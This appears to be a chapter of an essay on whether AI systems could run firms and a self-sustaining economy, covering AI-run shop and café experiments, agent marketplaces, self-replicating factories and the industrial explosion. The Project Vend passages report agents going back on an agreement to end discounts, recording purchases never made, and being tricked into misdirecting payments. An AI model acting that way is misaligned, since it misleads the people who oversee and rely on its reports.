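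Patel argues that because AI workers can be copied, Google could have a million equivalents of its best engineers, or copy a whole team that works well together and give each copy a different project. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally supervise 200,000 employees, but an AI chief executive could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself. These copies would review every change to the software and answer every customer, and a central model would then absorb what they had all learned. Patel thinks it might be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing for that model, because a single good decision could be worth billions.

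Companies made this way could also reproduce. Patel discusses the writer Gwern Branwen's question of why the best corporations have not copied themselves until their descendants run every industry. Branwen answers that corporations consist of people, who cannot be copied. An automated firm could duplicate its staff, habits and unwritten knowledge, try the copies in a hundred different businesses and keep the ones that succeeded.

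Copying is the best-supported part of this account, since developers already run many copies of every popular model. Merging what the copies learn is much less certain. Patel expects almost no miscommunication because copies would exchange their internal representations directly, but today's agents mostly exchange text. He also mentions that a narrower channel can be useful, because compressing a message can force the sender to work out what matters.

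Patel believes an automated firm would have no conflict of interest between the company and its staff, but a worse one between the company and its shareholders. The AI managers would know everything about the business, while the shareholders would know roughly as little as they do now. The firm would then need less internal supervision and more outside auditing.

He uses Coase's theory to predict that firms will become much larger, though he doubts one will absorb the whole economy. A firm's internal plans can drift from reality unless profits and losses correct them. However, Genewein and colleagues expect cheap AI to turn much cognitive work into a commodity with interchangeable suppliers. That would make such work easier to buy, as the fall from $8 to $1 does in the example above. Coase's theory therefore does not settle whether AI will make firms larger or smaller.

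Genewein and colleagues name large collectives of agents as one of four routes to superintelligence. Patel's firm is a collective directed from the centre. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, instead considers agents that trade with one another. It classifies such economies by whether they were designed or arose spontaneously, and by how easily their transactions affect the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect the present course to produce a vast, unplanned agent economy, connected closely enough to the human one that a crash among agents could hurt people too. They suggest digital credentials to identify agents, and auctions in which agents start with equal budgets.

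A central firm avoids bargaining between its copies, but it may repeat one mistake everywhere. Agents with separate owners would need contracts and a way to settle disputes, but a bad plan may ruin only one of them.

### Ownership, liability and shared mistakes

At present, people or companies have to own an agent's assets and answer for its actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that Air Canada's chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. An agent's purchases can also depend on a person's permission. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment with agents trading goods, a Claude agent offered $3 for nineteen ping-pong balls because its human had allowed it to buy itself a gift for under $5.

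Lawmakers could change this, but the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law may already allow software to control a company that no person owns. A founder would set up the company, adopt an agreement that binds it to the software's decisions, and withdraw. Other lawyers doubt this would work.

Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, already write some of their rules as computer programs. Imperial College London's *Are decentralised platforms really about to deliver a world without bosses?* distinguishes automation (carrying out decisions without human involvement) from independence (freedom from outside control). Only about 8 percent of the organisations it covers record votes and carry them out automatically. In the others, people act on the results.

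Legal personhood would allow a machine to own a smelter, but people would still run the courts and police that protect its ownership. Relying on them matters little if machines replace people within the existing economy. Machines operating independently, however, would have to enforce agreements among themselves, and a contract written in code cannot make anyone hand over a smelter. Evans and colleagues propose AI auditors that check other AI systems, though they expect people to remain part of these institutions.

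Auditors that share a model with the system they are checking may also share its mistakes. If any two of *n* copies have errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging their estimates reduces error only as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates would. At ρ = 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten independent estimates. At ρ = 0.5, they are worth two. Using models from different developers may not solve the problem. Elliot Kim, Kenny Peng and colleagues examined more than 350 models for *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors.

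### From an office fridge to a café

Since 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs have let AI models manage real businesses. The first was a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. A Claude model called Claudius chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves. The programmer Simon Willison records in *Project Vend* that Claudius was instructed to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

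Claudius lost money. Anthropic reports that when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told some customers to send money to an account that did not exist. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. When an employee questioned this, Claudius agreed to end discount codes but began offering them again within days.

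The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used newer models and better tools for tracking customers and costs. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic described this as rediscovering bureaucracy, because procedures provide institutional memory.

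Adding an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved lenient requests about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, so it was a poor check on Claudius's generosity. Another agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was more successful, and Anthropic attributes this partly to the agent's clearly separate role.

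Claudius and Cash were about to make a contract for January onions that would have broken a 1958 US law against onion futures, and a staff member had to tell them. Claudius also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. These mistakes show how much the shop relied on colleagues who knew the rules and wanted to keep it out of legal trouble.

By June 2026, Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that people could run the vending business much better. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which about 25 journalists tried to trick another agent. The agent rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, an improvement on Claudius, which had accepted an unsupported claim about how an entire department had voted. But when it had dozens of requests at once, the agent lost track of orders and recorded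 purchases it had not made. It finally bought everything the night before the journalists' conference.

Andon Labs has also opened a shop in San Francisco with a Claude-based manager called Luna. The lab gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card, and Luna chose the stock and interviewed about twenty people for jobs. Etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that a little over $60,000 remained after five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and running the AI had cost about the same. The lease was $7,500 a month, or $37,500 for five months. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

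Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Luna acted. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) adds that the lab had to prompt Luna to search its memory for the policy, and that people reviewed and carried out the dismissal. Luna was still lenient after moving to a newer model. In July, when it was running on Claude Fable 5, it recorded no problem after an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late.

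The staff use their own judgment as well as doing physical work. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports the clerk's remark that it was almost as if he were running the shop and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignores an instruction to check something at the back because he does not want to leave the sales floor unattended. Weyl has this kind of feedback in mind. The clerk also called Luna a "decent manager", mainly because it was flexible about time off.

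Andon's café in Stockholm opened in April 2026 with an AI manager called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini model. Mona arranged electricity, outdoor seating permits and accounts with wholesalers. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that after about a month the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on set-up. Mona had bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and Andon Labs suspected this was because earlier orders had dropped out of the model's context window. Other mistakes had less to do with memory. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes Andon's account that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded.

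The café was still losing money in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days and that AI costs often matched or exceeded the day's revenue. Mona had stopped ordering fresh food in the summer because some of it went to waste, according to *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), from the Vietnamese site Kenh14. Customers who came for lunch were leaving without buying anything, even though the lab had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model.

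Better models and procedures have therefore largely stopped agents from selling vending-machine goods at a loss, and agents are now harder to fool with forged documents. They still forget their own decisions, excuse poor work and stick with policies that drive customers away. Nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager, and many new cafés lose money at first, so it is unclear how much these faults contributed to the losses.

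### Simulated markets and a network of agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by researchers at Microsoft, simulated a market in which AI agents represented both buyers and sellers. Agents for 100 customers searched among 300 businesses, messaged the businesses' agents and paid for what they chose. The best models came close to the best possible result when the search tool showed them ideal matches, but they did much worse in larger, more realistic searches. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. Dishonest sellers also tricked some older models, including GPT-4o, into misdirecting payments, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted.

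This bias would weaken the incentive to make good products, because a market rewards them only if buyers compare what's on offer. Sellers would gain more by responding faster than by improving their products. Developers could reduce the problem by making agents wait for several offers, much as Anthropic made Claudius check its prices.

*TheAgentCompany* (2024), led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, simulated work inside a software company. Its 175 tasks covered programming, finance, personnel and administration, and agents sometimes had to ask simulated colleagues for information. The best agent initially completed 24 percent of the tasks, and one using Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 30 percent in 2025. One agent could not find the colleague it needed to ask, so it gave another user that colleague's name. Later in 2025, a system called MUSE set a new record with a smaller Gemini model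 by saving lessons from earlier tasks and using them in later ones, which suggests that saved lessons can make up for some of a model's weaknesses. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores do not show what agents can do now.

The largest public gathering of agents was Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026 and let people read but not post. Evans and colleagues saw it as an early glimpse of a society with billions of interacting minds. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents within days, though the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), David Holtz found that more than 93 percent of comments in the first few days received no reply and that over a third of messages were exact copies of popular templates. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), by Ming Li and colleagues,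 found that agents hardly changed in response to one another and did not develop a lasting consensus.

Moltbook is poor evidence about what agents could build together, since the agents on it had nothing to produce and their owners could tell them what to post. It does show that putting a million agents in one place is not enough to create institutions. The agents would also need reasons to keep agreements and a way to find out who had broken one.

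None of these experiments required machines to provide that enforcement. Sweden's labour authorities inspected the Stockholm café, which passed, and Andon Labs is the legal employer of the San Francisco staff. A harder test would have two AI-run firms with different owners trade physical goods for several years. If one firm delivered a faulty furnace lining, other machines would have to establish what had happened, decide who should pay and make the loser comply.

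## Machines, materials and supply chains

Production depends on mines, refineries, machine tools, power stations and transport, and much of this equipment exists to make or supply other equipment. Machines that ran an economy without people would have to repair and replace it as it wore out, and if they started with little, they would have to build it first. A court run by machines could order a supplier to replace a faulty furnace lining, for example, but the order would achieve nothing unless someone or something could dig the clay, fire the bricks and carry them to the smelter.

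### A toaster and a hundred million people

In 2009 the British designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a toaster from raw materials. He took apart the cheapest one he could find, which cost £3.94, and counted more than 400 parts. He limited his own version to five materials: steel, mica, plastic, copper and nickel. He failed to smelt iron ore in a homemade furnace but got a small lump of usable iron with a microwave oven. He melted Canadian coins for nickel and, unable to get crude oil, melted scrap plastic. After nine months and nearly £1,200, he plugged the toaster in, and the heating element began to melt within seconds.

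Unlike the makers of Read's pencil, Thwaites knew roughly how to do every step, because he could look it up. But he lacked equipment, and he still depended on an industrial economy for his microwave oven and his coins. His toaster cost about 300 times the shop price. A refinery or a steelworks is very expensive, but its cost is spread over so many products that it adds almost nothing to the cost of each toaster. A small settlement would not have enough customers to spread the cost this way.

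The science-fiction writer Charles Stross estimated in 2010 that it takes at least 100 million people to maintain the current level of technology without improving it. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* reprints much of his argument. He thought civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists. Even a field that needs only 500 people has to train about 20 new ones a year if a career lasts 25 years, and it needs teachers to do so. Stross also wrote that a ship's crew in the early nineteenth century could repair every important part of the ship with the tools on board, while no airline crew today could do the same for its plane.

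His upper limit was a billion people, roughly the population of the industrialised world. Tyler Cowen, replying in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010), guessed that people in a world of one billion, mostly from the richer countries, would be about 15 percent poorer. Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* arrives at about 600 million: 400 million Americans, 100 million people abroad who make goods for them, and another 100 million who supply those workers.

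None of these figures comes from a list of the jobs and equipment that an economy needs, so they are only informed guesses. They also count people, and a large part of Stross's total is people who train others. Machines could do without that part, because developers can copy a trained model. But eliminating that training would not make a plant that purifies yttrium any smaller.

### Know-how in a country's exports

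In *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity* (2009), César Hidalgo and Ricardo Hausmann described a way to estimate how much productive know-how a country has. They began by counting the products each country exports, leaving out any that make up a smaller share of its exports than of world trade. They also counted how many countries export each product. Few countries export X-ray machines, which suggests that making them takes unusual know-how. But a product can also have few exporters because few countries have the natural resource, as with diamonds.

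To separate the two cases, Hidalgo and Hausmann looked at what else the exporters sell. Countries that export X-ray machines sell a wide range of other things, while some diamond exporters sell little else. The method therefore gives each country the average score of its products, then gives each product the average score of the countries that export it, and repeats. Richer countries tend to score higher, and countries that scored well for their income tended to grow faster afterwards. An important weakness of the measure is that trade records count a phone as an export of the country that assembled it, even if all the difficult parts came from elsewhere.

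In *Why Information Grows* (2015), Hidalgo used the word "personbyte" for the most knowledge and know-how one person can hold. A product that needs 10,000 personbytes needs at least 10,000 people, and they have to be connected well enough to work together. He used this to explain why industries spread slowly between countries, because moving an industry means moving or rebuilding a network of people.

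A language model can hold far more written knowledge than one person, so the personbyte may not limit machines in the same way. However, written knowledge alone is not enough to start an industry. Almost every country can obtain the same textbooks and patents, yet countries' exports still differ enormously. We cannot attribute the whole difference to unwritten know-how, because poor countries also lack equipment, credit and reliable courts.

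### Adding up what production uses

To find out how much of everything an economy has to make, economists use input-output accounting, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Suppose an economy makes only steel and electricity. Making one unit of steel uses up 0.2 units of steel and 0.4 of electricity. Making one unit of electricity uses up 0.1 units of steel and 0.2 of electricity. A table called *A* holds these four numbers, with a column for each product:

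| Input | Per unit of steel | Per unit of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Electricity | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Let *d* be what final customers want, and *x* the total that the economy has to produce. Total output has to cover both what production uses, *Ax*, and what customers get:

*x* = *Ax* + *d*, and therefore *x* = (*I* − *A*)^(−1)*d*,

where *I* is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. If customers want 30 units of steel and 60 of electricity, the formula gives 50 units of steel and 100 of electricity. To check the steel, the steelworks uses 0.2 × 50 = 10 units and the power stations use 0.1 × 100 = 10, which leaves 30 for customers.

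The same answer comes from following the inputs back one round at a time. Making the customers' 30 and 60 units uses up 12 units of steel and 24 of electricity. Making those uses up 4.8 and 9.6, and so on. In this example each round is 40 percent of the one before, so total steel is

30 + 12 + 4.8 + 1.92 + … = 30 / (1 − 0.4) = 50.

An economy can supply itself only if its production uses up less than it yields. If the successive rounds of inputs did not shrink, the economy would use up everything it made and have nothing left for anyone.

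Cockshott wanted planners to do this calculation, which is easy even for millions of products. But the tables have two gaps that matter for whether machines could reproduce the physical base. First, they count the materials that production uses up but not durable equipment, such as a rolling mill that lasts twenty years, which is recorded elsewhere in the accounts. Second, they group products together. The most detailed American table has about 400 industries, so a single row may cover thousands of different parts, and a factory that looks self-sufficient in the table could still stop for lack of one kind of bearing.

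### A machine that builds its own copy

In the 1940s, John von Neumann began working out how a machine could reproduce itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) recounts that many people thought the idea was contradictory, because the machine would need a complete description of itself to make a copy. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

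Von Neumann solved this by using the description in two ways. His imagined machine floats in a "sea" of spare parts and carries a tape of instructions. It follows the instructions to find the right parts and join them into a second machine, which has a blank tape. It then copies its own tape onto the blank one without following the instructions. The tape describes everything except itself, which avoids an endless series of descriptions within descriptions. Living cells also use DNA in both ways.

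He later produced a mathematical version on an endless checkerboard, where each square can be in any of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. There he could prove that a pattern of squares can build any other pattern of a certain kind, including a copy of itself, so there is no logical obstacle to a machine that reproduces.

The proof doesn't cover where the parts come from. Freitas and Gilbreath mention a robot that copies itself by inserting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. That counts as reproduction only in a trivial sense, because somebody else has done almost all the work. To learn anything about rebuilding an economy, we have to ask what the machine starts with and what it takes from outside.

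### A factory on the Moon

In a 1980 NASA summer study edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, one team designed a factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself from lunar soil. Robots would dig the soil and melt some of it into paving slabs for the floor. A chemical section would separate the rest into elements, a fabrication section would cast and machine parts, and an assembly section would turn the parts into machines, all under a roof of solar cells. The starting factory, or seed, would weigh 100 tonnes, measure 120 metres across and draw 1.7 megawatts. It would produce 100 tonnes of its own components a year, enough for one copy.

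These numbers are assumptions. Freitas and Merkle explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that the team chose 100 tonnes partly because NASA could plausibly land that much and partly because the figure had already come up in public discussion. The team chose a replication time of one year for similar reasons. Freitas and Gilbreath state that nobody knows the minimum size of a machine economy that can supply itself.

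Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculated that such a factory could grow to an output of a million tonnes a year within ten years, and to more than four billion within eighteen, about as much as all human industry produced. If the number of factories simply doubled every year after a one-year setup, there would be 131,072 (2¹⁷) after eighteen years, producing about 13 million tonnes a year. The four-billion-tonne figure is about 300 times as high because it assumes that all existing factories cooperate perfectly on each new one, and that each new one starts helping at once.

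The team also asked whether lunar soil contains the right elements. For each element, the amount of soil needed to make a kilogram of machinery is

*R* = *O* / (*E* · *I*),

where *O* is the element's share of the machinery, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction that the chemical plant manages to extract, which the team put at 0.93. Iron makes up 13.2 percent of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, so if machinery is half iron, a kilogram takes 0.5 / (0.93 × 0.132), or about 4 kilograms of soil. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million. Machinery that is just 1 percent copper takes about 750 kilograms.

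A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need nearly 3,000 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery to supply its scarcest element. The team's own design used only 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms. A designer can therefore make a factory much more self-sufficient by avoiding rare materials, for example by using aluminium cable instead of copper. In every version, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil could supply more than 90 percent of each kilogram of machinery, so most of the digging was for the last few percent.

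### The last few percent

Closure, the share of its own parts and materials that a system makes for itself, is hardest to raise when it is already high. Each machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own, and the system may be unable to make some of those too. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that this process ends only if each part requires, on average, less than one new part. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) adds that a factory with full closure would need a wider range of processes than one with 80 percent closure, and so would be heavier.

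Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had expected 90 to 96 percent closure. The rest would consist of "vitamin parts", such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but difficult to make. These percentages seem close to complete, but the imports grow with the system. A 100-tonne factory with 96 percent closure needs 4 tonnes of imports for each copy. Twenty doublings turn one factory into 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, so 1,048,575 of them are new:

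1,048,575 × 4 ≈ 4.2 million tonnes.

| Closure | Imports for one copy | Imports for twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 10.5 million tonnes |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 4.2 million tonnes |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 1.05 million tonnes |

Half of each total goes into the last doubling. At 100 tonnes a landing, 4.2 million tonnes would take about 42,000 landings.

Incomplete closure also sets a minimum cost per kilogram. *Are self replicating machines feasible* considers a one-tonne seed factory that costs $2 billion to deliver to the Moon, at $2 million a kilogram. If the copies need nothing from Earth, spreading that cost over a million of them brings it down to $2 a kilogram. At 96 percent closure, however, each one-tonne copy needs 40 kilograms of imports, which cost $80 million to deliver, or $80,000 per kilogram of factory. The average cost cannot fall below that, however many copies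 the machines make, unless transport gets cheaper or closure improves.

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016), a NASA study first released in 2013, proposes raising closure in stages. The plan starts with landing about 8 tonnes of robots, 3D printers and chemical plants, which would make cruder machines rather than copies of themselves. This second generation would weigh 2.5 times as much for the same job, because the first could produce only poor alloys. Each later generation would make better materials and a larger share of its own electronics, rising from 90 percent in the third generation to 95, 99 and finally 100 percent in the sixth. People on Earth would control the robots at first, then gradually hand more control to software.

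In the cheapest version of Metzger and colleagues' model, rockets deliver 12 tonnes over the whole programme, and the Moon ends up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. In a faster version, 41 tonnes delivered grow into as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. When they ran the model without local chip-making, imports grew exponentially. They conclude that within a few decades even something as light as chips would cost too much to launch, so the settlement would have to build its own chip-making machines.

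Metzger and colleagues describe their spreadsheet model as a very rough assessment. It assumes printers that make 0.5 kilograms of parts an hour, when those on sale made 0.10 to 0.15. At the slower speed, each generation of machines would need up to ten years to build the next, while its own parts wore out. More importantly, the model sets a target for the share of electronics made on the Moon but includes no method for reaching it. Metzger and colleagues expected that after a couple of decades of progress, robots would build chip-making machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth, but more than a decade later, these machines are still difficult to build on Earth.

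Existing machines fall far short of these designs. The RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer designed in Britain, could make about half of its own parts by 2008, not counting nuts and bolts. Its owners bought the motors, electronics and plastic, and assembled the copy by hand. Freitas and Gilbreath proposed a series of milestones, beginning with a system that duplicates itself from ready-made parts. Later ones include a system that also makes something useful, one that starts from bars and sheets of material, and one that starts from raw materials. Laboratories have reached the first milestone with small machines that assemble copies of themselves from ready-made modules, in much the same way as the robot with the fuse.

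### The industrial explosion

On Earth, machines could draw on the whole economy until they could replace it. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that once AI can do all human thinking, physical production will also grow extremely fast, in three stages. They call the paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

In the first stage, people do the physical work and AI directs them, for example through phones that monitor what a worker is doing and give advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better instructions would double the output of the average worker, better-run firms would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again, for a total increase of about tenfold. The tripling comes from comparing the best firms with average ones, but besides good management, the best firms also have better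 machines and easier customers, which an AI manager could not give to every firm at once.

In the second stage, robots replace the people, and the factories build more factories and more robots. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the first doubling would take. The first uses the value that American manufacturers add each year, which is a little under half the value of their buildings and equipment. At that rate, factories devoted entirely to making factories might double in about two years. The second method estimates how long a robot would take to earn its own cost. A humanoid robot that costs $100,000, works day and night and is twice as productive as an average labourer would do work worth $240,000 a year, and so pay for itself in five months. Because the robots would also have to build new factories rather than rent existing ones, the estimate rises to between one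 and two years. Abundant AI labour would shorten both estimates to roughly a year, although an appendix to the note also gives "a few years".

The doublings should then get faster. In most industries, costs fall by a fixed proportion each time total production doubles. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate of robots to double after every one to five doublings in their number. Suppose it takes three, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the next three take nine months. However many follow, the total never passes

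3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years.

They put the Earth's limit at about 10¹⁴ robots, a billion times the number of humanoid robots made by 2025. Reaching it would take thirty doublings. On these assumptions, the thirtieth would take about 17 hours. If robots never got cheaper, all thirty would take thirty years. If the first doubling took two years and the rate of growth doubled only after every five doublings, all thirty would take nearly twenty years. The forecast of an explosion therefore depends on the learning curve at least as much as on how long the first doubling takes.

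Davidson and Hadshar doubt that doublings could take only hours. They take days or weeks as the limit, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. In the last stage, extremely small machines would do the building, since small things tend to replicate faster. A reader commenting on *The Industrial Explosion* objects that animals show only that such speeds are possible, and that a good designer might do better than evolution. That is fair, but the comparison also makes fast doubling look easier for machines than it is. A rat eats food that plants and other animals have already made, so it has something like von Neumann's sea of parts. A self-sufficient economy is more like the whole ecosystem that feeds the rat, and ecosystems take much longer than six weeks to double.

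The two-year estimate for factories has a similar problem, because it compares manufacturers' output with only their own equipment. It leaves out mines, power stations, railways and ports, which would also have to double if the economy did. The researcher Damon Binder has tried to include them by using input-output tables for an economy in which labour is free. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* reports that he still gets a doubling time of about a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. A forum user who reposted Fin Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

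Davidson and Hadshar accept that some equipment may get cheaper more slowly than robots and hold everything else back. They worry less about raw materials, because shortages have never capped economic growth. But past growth was a few percent a year, which gave people time to find substitutes and open mines. The International Energy Agency has estimated that it takes more than sixteen years on average to go from discovering a deposit to producing from it. Machines could speed up the construction and paperwork, but in sixteen years an economy that doubled every year would become over 60,000 times as large.

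For a time, production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years. Each of those industries was small when it grew that fast and could take steel, machinery and workers from a much larger economy, which the economy as a whole cannot do.

### Robots, dark factories and chips

Robots have been making robots for a long time. Freitas and Zachary described a factory that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc was planning near Lake Yamanaka, where robots would build other robots with only 100 people supervising. They expected such factories to make robots cheaper, which would increase demand, lead to more automation and make robots cheaper still.

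The number of industrial robots is growing, but slowly. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new ones in 2024 and about 4.7 million in use, 9 percent more than a year earlier. At that rate, the number in use doubles in about eight years. One reason it isn't growing faster is that most of these robots are arms that repeat programmed movements, so there are many jobs they cannot do. Humanoid robots are meant to do those jobs, but the research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped only about 13,000 of them in 2025, while more than 400 million people work in manufacturing. Production of humanoids could rise a great deal in a few years if they learned skills like those Physical Intelligence has been teaching robots. For now, production is far too small to show whether robots could sustain their own growth.

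A "dark factory" has so few people on the production line that it can run with the lights off. In 2024 the Chinese company Xiaomi opened one in Beijing that can make ten million phones a year. It is strong evidence that machines can take over assembly, which used to employ enormous numbers of people. But its parts come from hundreds of other factories, and people still design and repair the production lines. Because it assembles finished screens, batteries and chips, its closure is closer to that of the robot with the fuse than to that of the factory on the Moon.

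The chips are the hardest part to replace. To print the finest patterns on them, manufacturers use extreme ultraviolet light, which a machine produces by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells these machines, and it sold 44 of them in 2024. Each weighs about 180 tonnes and has more than 100,000 parts from about 5,000 suppliers. NASA's team allowed 7 tonnes for its entire chip plant. A single ASML machine weighs nearly twice as much as the whole seed factory, and a chip plant needs hundreds of other machines.

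China has shown how hard it is to copy even one link in this chain. It has plenty of money, engineers and factories, and a strong reason to try, because the Dutch government does not allow ASML to sell it the machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers and parts from older machines. The prototype produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. Collins similarly found with the laser that people who had done the work before were more useful than documents. But the prototype also suggests that the know-how can eventually be acquired.

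A machine economy could use simple chips for some tasks. In 2021 an American student, Sam Zeloof, made a chip with about 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage, using second-hand equipment and purchased silicon wafers. Chips only slightly better than that can control a motor or a valve. Metzger and colleagues planned for the first lunar chips to be much cruder than those on Earth. But the AI running a settlement would need far better chips. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for language models, has 80 billion transistors. A settlement that could make only simple chips would keep its pumps running but gradually lose its AI as the processors it had brought with it failed.

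### Starting with everything, or with a hundred tonnes

Machines that took over the existing economy would not face the problem of closure in this form. The world already makes all its own machines and imports nothing except sunlight. If everybody stopped work, ASML's factory, its suppliers' factories and the mines that supply them would still be there, with spare parts in the warehouses. Machines would need to replace the labour at every step, including the rare jobs that only a few hundred people do. They could pass the test of independent operation without anyone establishing how small a self-sufficient economy can be.

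People and machines would also have time to prepare, because they could automate one plant at a time while the rest kept working, and leave the hard cases until last. The best measure of progress would be the human hours still needed to build and maintain a robot, including the hours spent making its steel, its chips and the machines that made the chips. Analysts can add up these hours with an input-output table, as they do for electricity. Nobody has published such a figure for the new humanoid robots, but their makers still buy almost everything from industries that employ many people.

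For machines that rebuild from little, almost everything depends on the size of the starting stock. Proposals range from NASA's 100 tonnes down to a kit of two robots, a small furnace, moulds, mirrors and solar panels. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* puts that kit at five to ten tonnes, and people would direct it from Earth as it grew. All of these designs exist only on paper. Stross said that a human settlement on Mars might be practical if we could start by putting a hundred million people there. Machines should need a much smaller start, but no experiment shows how much smaller.

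A settlement could delay making its own chips by bringing a supply. Suppose each copy of its factory needs 10 kilograms of chips and the settlement brings one tonne, enough for 100 copies. Growing from one factory to 64 takes six doublings and uses the chips for 63 copies. The seventh doubling would need chips for another 64 copies, but only enough for 37 would remain. A second tonne would allow the seventh doubling but not an eighth. At one doubling a year, that gives the settlement only one more year to build a chip plant, though it could also choose to grow more slowly.

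## Bottlenecks: what happens when only part of the economy is automated

A lunar settlement that has run out of chips cannot build another factory, no matter how much steel it makes. The chips have become a bottleneck, a task or input that limits total output however abundant the others are. Something similar could happen on Earth if machines took over only part of the work. AI systems already write, calculate and program cheaply, but people still do most of the lifting, fitting and repairing. How much richer partial automation makes a society depends on how far the work AI does cheaply can replace work that is still scarce.

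### More thinking, the same number of hands

Suppose all work is either cognitive, *C*, or physical, *P*. Economists often use this formula to combine two such inputs into total output, *Y*:

*Y* = (½*C*^ρ + ½*P*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

*C* and *P* both start at 1, so *Y* also starts at 1. The number ρ measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If ρ is −1 and AI makes cognitive work ten times as plentiful, output becomes

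*Y* = 1 / (½ × 1/10 + ½) = 1/0.55 ≈ 1.82.

Even unlimited cognitive work only reduces the first term in the brackets to zero, which leaves *Y* = 2. After that, output can grow only as fast as physical work does. But if ρ is 0.5, tenfold cognitive work gives *Y* = (½√10 + ½)² ≈ 4.33, and output has no ceiling as cognitive work increases.

| ρ | Output with tenfold *C* | Output with unlimited *C* |
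|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.33 | no limit |
| close to 0 | 3.16 | no limit |
| −1 | 1.82 | 2 |
| −3 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

The inputs are substitutes when ρ is positive, like copper and aluminium in a cable, and complements when ρ is negative, like a surgeon and an operating theatre. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. The elasticity is 0.5 when ρ is −1 and 0.25 when ρ is −3, and any elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling on output.

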